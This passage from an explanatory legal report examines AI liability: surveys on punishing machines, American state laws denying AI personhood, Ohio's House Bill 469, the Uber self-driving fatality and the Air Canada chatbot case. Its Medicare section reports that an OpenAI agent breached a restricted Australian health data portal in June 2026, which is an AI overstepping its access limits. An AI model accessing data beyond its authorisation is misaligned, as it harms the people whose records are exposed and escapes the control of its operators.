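|---|---|---|
| Responsible for the harm | 1.48 | 2.34 |
| Deserving of punishment | 1.42 | 2.41 |
| Aware of the act | 0.54 | 1.92 |

People therefore wanted to punish machines, though less than humans. According to the paper's abstract, participants recognised no mental state in the machines, but the average of 0.54 means that they saw the machines as slightly aware.

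On separate scales from −2 to 2, participants doubted that punishment would deter the machines from future offences (−0.75) or achieve retribution (−0.89). They also opposed letting machines hold assets (−0.96) or be physically independent (−0.55), which Lima and colleagues treat as preconditions of civil and criminal liability respectively. They were more hopeful that the machines could learn from their mistakes (0.55).

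Part of the apparent contradiction in these averages may come from different people holding different views. Participants who expected punishment to deter the machines also tended to want more of it, with a correlation of 0.34. They were asked only about deterring the machines, so their answers are not evidence for or against the claim that punishing an AI would deter its makers. Participants also thought the manufacturers and others involved deserved punishment, but the study did not test whether punishing those people would make participants less keen to punish the machine.

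Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025), in *Till I can get my satisfaction*, call for research on people's desire to punish AI. They warn of a "satisfaction gap" if the law's response leaves victims feeling that nobody has dealt with the real culprit. In an older experiment they describe, people who learned that a computer had split money unfairly gave up some of their own to reduce the computer's share, and later acknowledged that money meant nothing to it. The desire to punish seems real, but it's a poor guide to what the law should do.

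### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

A breach does not prove that anyone committed a crime. The closest offence is probably unauthorised access to restricted data, under section 478.1 of Australia's Criminal Code. A prosecutor would have to prove that a person caused unauthorised access to data behind an access control, intended to cause that access, and knew it was unauthorised.

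A case against the agent would fail because the offence applies to a "person", which in Australian federal statutes covers individuals and bodies such as companies. If Parliament extended the offence to AI, the prosecutor would need evidence, perhaps from the agent's logs, that the agent was trying to get in and knew it lacked permission. An agent that mistook restricted records for public ones would lack the required knowledge. The prosecutor would also have to decide whether the defendant was the copy that entered the portal or the model behind every copy. Deleting one copy would cost OpenAI almost nothing, and the company wouldn't need a conviction to retrain the model.

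An employee who told the agent to enter the portal, knowing that this was unauthorised, would be in the same position as anyone who hacks with software. An employee who gave the agent a lawful task would be much harder to convict. Under the Code, people intend a result if they mean to bring it about or are aware that it will happen in the ordinary course of events. Knowing that an agent might break in is at most recklessness, which isn't enough for this offence. The approach that Gervais and Nay favour would therefore need a different offence, such as reckless deployment.

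Against the company, the prosecutor would use Part 2.5 of the Code, which allows a court to convict a company of any offence, including one punishable by imprisonment. An employee, agent or officer must have committed the physical act while acting within their job or authority. It's doubtful that "agent" includes software. But a person causes access under the Code if their conduct substantially contributes to it, so the prosecutor could rely on the conduct of the employees who launched the AI.

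The prosecutor would also have to prove that the company expressly, tacitly or impliedly authorised or permitted the offence. They could do this with evidence about the board or a senior manager, or by proving that the company's culture encouraged or tolerated breaking this particular law, or that the company failed to maintain a culture that required compliance with it. Under the culture rules, a company could in principle be guilty even if no single employee intended the access, which would close part of the responsibility gap without making the AI a person. But courts have rarely applied these rules, and general carelessness about AI safety might not be enough.

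Making the agent a legal person could also affect the human defendants. Under the Code, someone can be guilty of an offence they commit by procuring the conduct of "another person". That rule would cover people who use AI agents only if the agents were persons. But personhood could also help the defence. In *R v Kennedy* (2007), the House of Lords quashed the manslaughter conviction of a man who had prepared a heroin syringe for someone else, because the user had freely chosen to inject himself. An employee or a company might similarly argue that a legally responsible AI had made a free choice that broke the chain of causation. The argument would be weaker where causation requires only a substantial contribution, as in the Australian access offence, and a legislature could exclude it by providing that an AI's act never breaks the chain.

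## American laws that deny AI personhood

Four American states have passed exclusion laws, which declare that an AI system is not, or may not become, a legal person. Idaho passed the first in 2022, followed by North Dakota in 2023, Utah in 2024 and Tennessee in 2026. Legislators in eight other states have considered similar bills, according to *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a survey of these laws. Some sponsors want to stop people from blaming a machine for what they did with it. Bryson and her co-authors had a similar worry about electronic persons.

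### The four laws in force

Idaho passed the first American law denying AI personhood, though AI was incidental to it. The law says that AI, nonhuman animals, environmental elements and inanimate objects "shall not be granted personhood in the state of Idaho". Tammy Nichols, the Idaho representative who introduced it, warned her colleagues about orangutans with legal rights, a tree that owned itself and brothels staffed by robots, according to *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026).

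North Dakota's bill began as a similar ban that would have covered even corporations. Legislators replaced the ban with a general definition of "person" that excludes AI and applies when interpreting the state's statutes. Liebman notes that the final law does not prohibit anyone from granting personhood.

Utah's law is the strictest. A governmental entity "may not grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" AI or ten other categories, including weather and astronomical objects. The full text, in AGORA's *Utah HB 249 (Utah Legal Personhood Amendments)* (2024), counts the courts and the Legislature as governmental entities. The ban matters more for judges than for the Legislature, which can repeal it. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal rights group, has challenged the law as a breach of the separation of powers, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness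 Without an Exit*.

Tennessee's law deals only with AI and other machines. Its sponsors cited AI chief executives, chatbots on election ballots and the suicides of people attached to AI companions, in Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026). The original bill also defined "life" and "human being", but the Senate cut it to a single rule. Under that rule, quoted in LegiList's *SB 837*, a "person" in the state code does not include AI, an algorithm, software, computer hardware "or any type of machine". The House passed the bill 93 to 2 and the Senate 26 to 6, and it became law in April 2026, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy.

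Tennessee's motor vehicle code, by contrast, had earlier defined "person" to include "an engaged ADS", an automated driving system that is switched on. The Drive's *Automated Driving Systems Are Considered People in Tennessee* notes that such a system still did not have a human driver's duty to make sure children wore seat belts. Courts often treat a specific definition as an exception to a general one, so the 2026 law may not have displaced the definition in the motor vehicle code.

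These laws differ in how far they rule out convicting an AI. In Tennessee and North Dakota, an offence that applies to "a person" generally cannot cover an AI, but a later legislature could write an offence that names AI systems. Utah's ban defines legal personhood as the "legal rights and obligations" of an individual or another person. A court would have to decide whether the ban covers the status Abbott and Sarch imagined, which has obligations but no rights.

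### Bills in Oklahoma, Missouri and Ohio

In March 2026, Oklahoma's House voted 94 to 2 for a ban like Idaho's. The bill was ready for Senate debate by 21 April, the date of the last action listed in LegiList's *HB 3546*, but the session ended in May without a final vote. Missouri's legislature also finished its session in May without passing its bill, Missouri General Assembly's *House Bill No. 1746*. AI Frontiers' *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), a September commentary, lists no enacted law from either state.

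Ohio's House Bill 469, which Thaddeus Claggett introduced in September 2025, is still pending. The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* lists three committee hearings that autumn and no vote. Trau (2026) reported in *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends* that lawmakers were unlikely to pass any AI rules before their December deadline, when pending bills lapse.

### What Ohio's bill would do

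The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* goes much further than the enacted laws. It would declare AI nonsentient, void any marriage to an AI, and bar AI systems from owning property or serving as company officers. Claggett mainly wanted courts to say "it is the human who transgressed, not some machine that somebody hid behind", as quoted by Evans (2025) in *What’s in Ohio’s proposal banning AI personhood*.

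Section 1357.06 contributes most to that aim. It makes harm from an AI "the responsibility of the owner or user who directed or employed the AI", even when someone misused it. This looks like strict liability, since it does not mention fault. But section 1357.07 adds that poor supervision "may constitute negligence", and a victim would not need to prove negligence if owners were strictly liable. The bill also does not explain how to choose between the owner and the user when they are different people.

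Under the bill, developers and manufacturers would be liable only for defects or negligence. However, it defines an "owner" as anyone who "creates, controls, deploys, operates" or otherwise has authority over an AI, so a developer could also be subject to the rule for owners. The rule on defects may also be weak. Cory Scott, who runs a cybersecurity centre at Cleveland State University, told Evans that product liability law generally does not cover software.

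Section 1357.08 of Ohio's bill says that "any attempt to hold an AI system liable is void". That would defeat a victim who sued the AI, but Claggett was worried about companies that blame their AI. A company that says its AI did something nobody could have foreseen is defending itself against a negligence claim, without asking a court to hold the AI liable. Missouri's drafters dealt with this excuse more directly by voiding any attempt to "shift blame solely onto an AI system". *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (Strohacker, 2025), written by the Ohio legislature's lawyer, notes that Ohio's bill defines "emergent properties", meaning behaviour that nobody specifically programmed, but never uses the term again.

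Section 1357.11 concerns parent companies, other controlling entities and "key stakeholders". A victim could use veil-piercing to hold them liable for violations of the bill only by proving one of three things:

- someone intentionally gave an AI subsidiary too little money, to avoid paying damages;
- someone used a corporate structure to misrepresent, obscure or deflect liability;
- the parent or another controlling party directly controlled decisions about the AI while trying to shield itself behind layers of companies.

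The Missouri General Assembly's bill lists nearly the same conditions as Ohio's House Bill 469, but as grounds on which courts "may pierce the corporate veil". The Ohio bill starts from the rule that parent companies have "no liability" of this kind. The difference is smaller than the wording suggests, because shareholders are normally not liable for a company's debts anyway. Ohio's Supreme Court already requires a claimant to prove that the parent completely controlled the company, used that control to commit fraud or a similarly unlawful act, and caused a loss by doing so. Under House Bill 469, proving a single condition would be enough, so a victim who could prove deliberate underfunding might do better than under the existing test.

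The conditions depend largely on proving a motive. If a parent company leaves its AI subsidiary with $50,000 because it never thought about the risk, and the AI then causes $1 million of harm, the parent would probably owe nothing unless it was itself an owner or user of the AI.

A parent company that does exercise authority over the AI is an "owner", and a victim could claim against it under section 1357.06 without piercing the corporate veil. Strohacker reads the protection more broadly, so that parents "may only be held liable" if a victim proves one of the conditions. On that reading, a parent that openly ran the AI could escape liability, which would defeat the purpose of the bill. The text supports the narrower reading, since it refers specifically to veil-piercing and bars companies from using exemptions in corporate law to evade responsibility for direct harm. Even so, a company that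 could no longer blame the AI might still blame a subsidiary.

Ohio's House Bill 469 would not create a crime. An offence in Ohio needs a penalty as well as a prohibition or duty, and the bill contains no penalties.

### Blaming the AI in a criminal court

In September 2026 Adrielle Camuel, a Democratic state representative in Kentucky, proposed legislation to confirm that AI is not a person and cannot be "used as a shield from criminal liability", according to James (2026) in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*. She wants to ensure that nobody escapes responsibility for a crime by using AI to commit it, as Buczek (2026) reports in *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility*.

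People who deliberately use AI to commit a crime are already liable for it, and limited liability is no defence. A fraudster who has an AI phone pensioners and pretend to be their bank is using the AI as a tool, much as an earlier fraudster might have used forged letters. The prosecutor has to prove the fraudster's intention and can ignore the AI's.

The law reaches the same result when the "tool" is a blameless human being. In *R v Michael* (1840), an English case, a mother who wanted her baby dead gave a nurse some laudanum and called it medicine. The nurse left it on a mantelpiece, where a five-year-old found it and gave the baby a fatal dose. The mother was guilty of murder because the five-year-old was an innocent agent, even though she had not planned for the poison to reach the baby that way. A court could take the same view of an AI that carried out its user's criminal plan in an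 unexpected way.

This reasoning is weaker if the law treats the AI as a responsible offender, because a defendant could then rely on *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), the heroin case. That ruling covered only a "fully-informed and responsible adult", since the law makes allowances for children and for people acting under deception or duress. Current AI systems are not responsible adults in this sense, so the defence would become plausible only if a legislature decided that an AI could understand the law and deserve punishment for breaking it. The case also does not bind American courts. Many of them ask whether the intervening act was foreseeable, and a user who ordered the crime would struggle to argue that it was not.

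Even if the argument worked, the user could still be convicted as an accomplice. Someone who hires a killer does not personally cause the death but is guilty as an accomplice and usually faces the same maximum sentence. To convict the user on this basis, however, the prosecutor would first have to show that the AI committed the offence, including any guilty mind the offence requires.

The prosecutor would also have to prove more about the user if the AI were the offender. Suppose someone tells an AI agent to take a rival's website offline, knowing that the agent may well destroy the rival's data, and recklessness is enough for the offence of damaging property. If the AI is a tool, the user's awareness of the risk could meet that standard. If the AI is the offender, the Model Penal Code would require proof that the user's purpose was to promote or facilitate its crime. English courts have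 held since 2016 that foreseeing someone else's crime is only evidence of an intention to assist or encourage it.

The shield argument has some basis in criminal law, but only against proposals to make AI a responsible offender. An electronic person that could only owe damages would help a defendant much less. A legislature that made AI criminally liable could also provide that anyone who uses an AI to commit a crime is guilty as if they had performed its acts themselves.

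### The Uber case

Denying personhood to AI does not identify which human is guilty when an AI system causes harm. In March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, at night when it struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the driving system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly predicted her path. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had also disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever the system was driving, and had reduced the number of operators in each test car from two to one.

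The operator that night, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. The Board gave her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor.

In March 2019 a county prosecutor announced that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

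An exclusion law would have changed none of this, because the software was not a legal person and nobody could have charged it. Uber was a legal person, and Arizona law allows prosecutors to charge companies, but the people who made the decisions about braking and staffing were much further from the crash than Vasquez was. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in Vasquez's position a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks, so the difficulty was with criminal liability rather than compensation. A specific duty to test and supervise such systems, with penalties for the company and its managers, would have been more useful to prosecutors than a law denying AI personhood.

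### Whether the bans are premature

Critics also argue more generally that the law can already hold several parties responsible for one harm, and that a ban on AI liability "does not sharpen corporate accountability" (*Can AI be conscious in Ohio*). A Canadian case supports them. When Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about fares, the airline in effect argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay, without needing an exclusion law.

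Critics also complain that the bans close off options that may become useful. According to the AI Frontiers commentary, a future AI with goals of its own might respond to legal penalties, such as losing access to computing power. Alexander and Simon (2025) object in *Ohio's AI personhood ban risks outlawing the future* that Ohio's definition of AI could cover brain implants and prosthetic limbs. Tony Rost, in The Regulatory Review, proposes that the bans expire after ten years unless legislators renew them.

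Sponsors reply that waiting is riskier. Mark Pody, Tennessee's Senate sponsor, wanted to rule out AI personhood while AI was "still in its infancy". In the Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Maynard AI Safeguards Pass First Committee* (2026), Maynard, the state's sponsor, argued that his bill would stop people from using AI to "avoid accountability under our laws". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that supports the Ohio bill, told Evans that without the bill, a company could deploy an AI agent and deny responsibility for the harm it caused.

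The sponsors are right that a clear rule would stop a court from accepting Air Canada's argument. The critics probably overstate how permanent a ban is, since a legislature can repeal it. But the bans do little to stop companies that want to shield themselves from liability. As AI Frontiers points out, none of the four enacted laws clearly stops someone from setting up an ordinary company and letting AI agents run it. Ohio's bill would at least prohibit AI officers and managers. The bill's most useful provisions, on owners' responsibility, supervision and reporting serious incidents, would work just as well without the ban on personhood.
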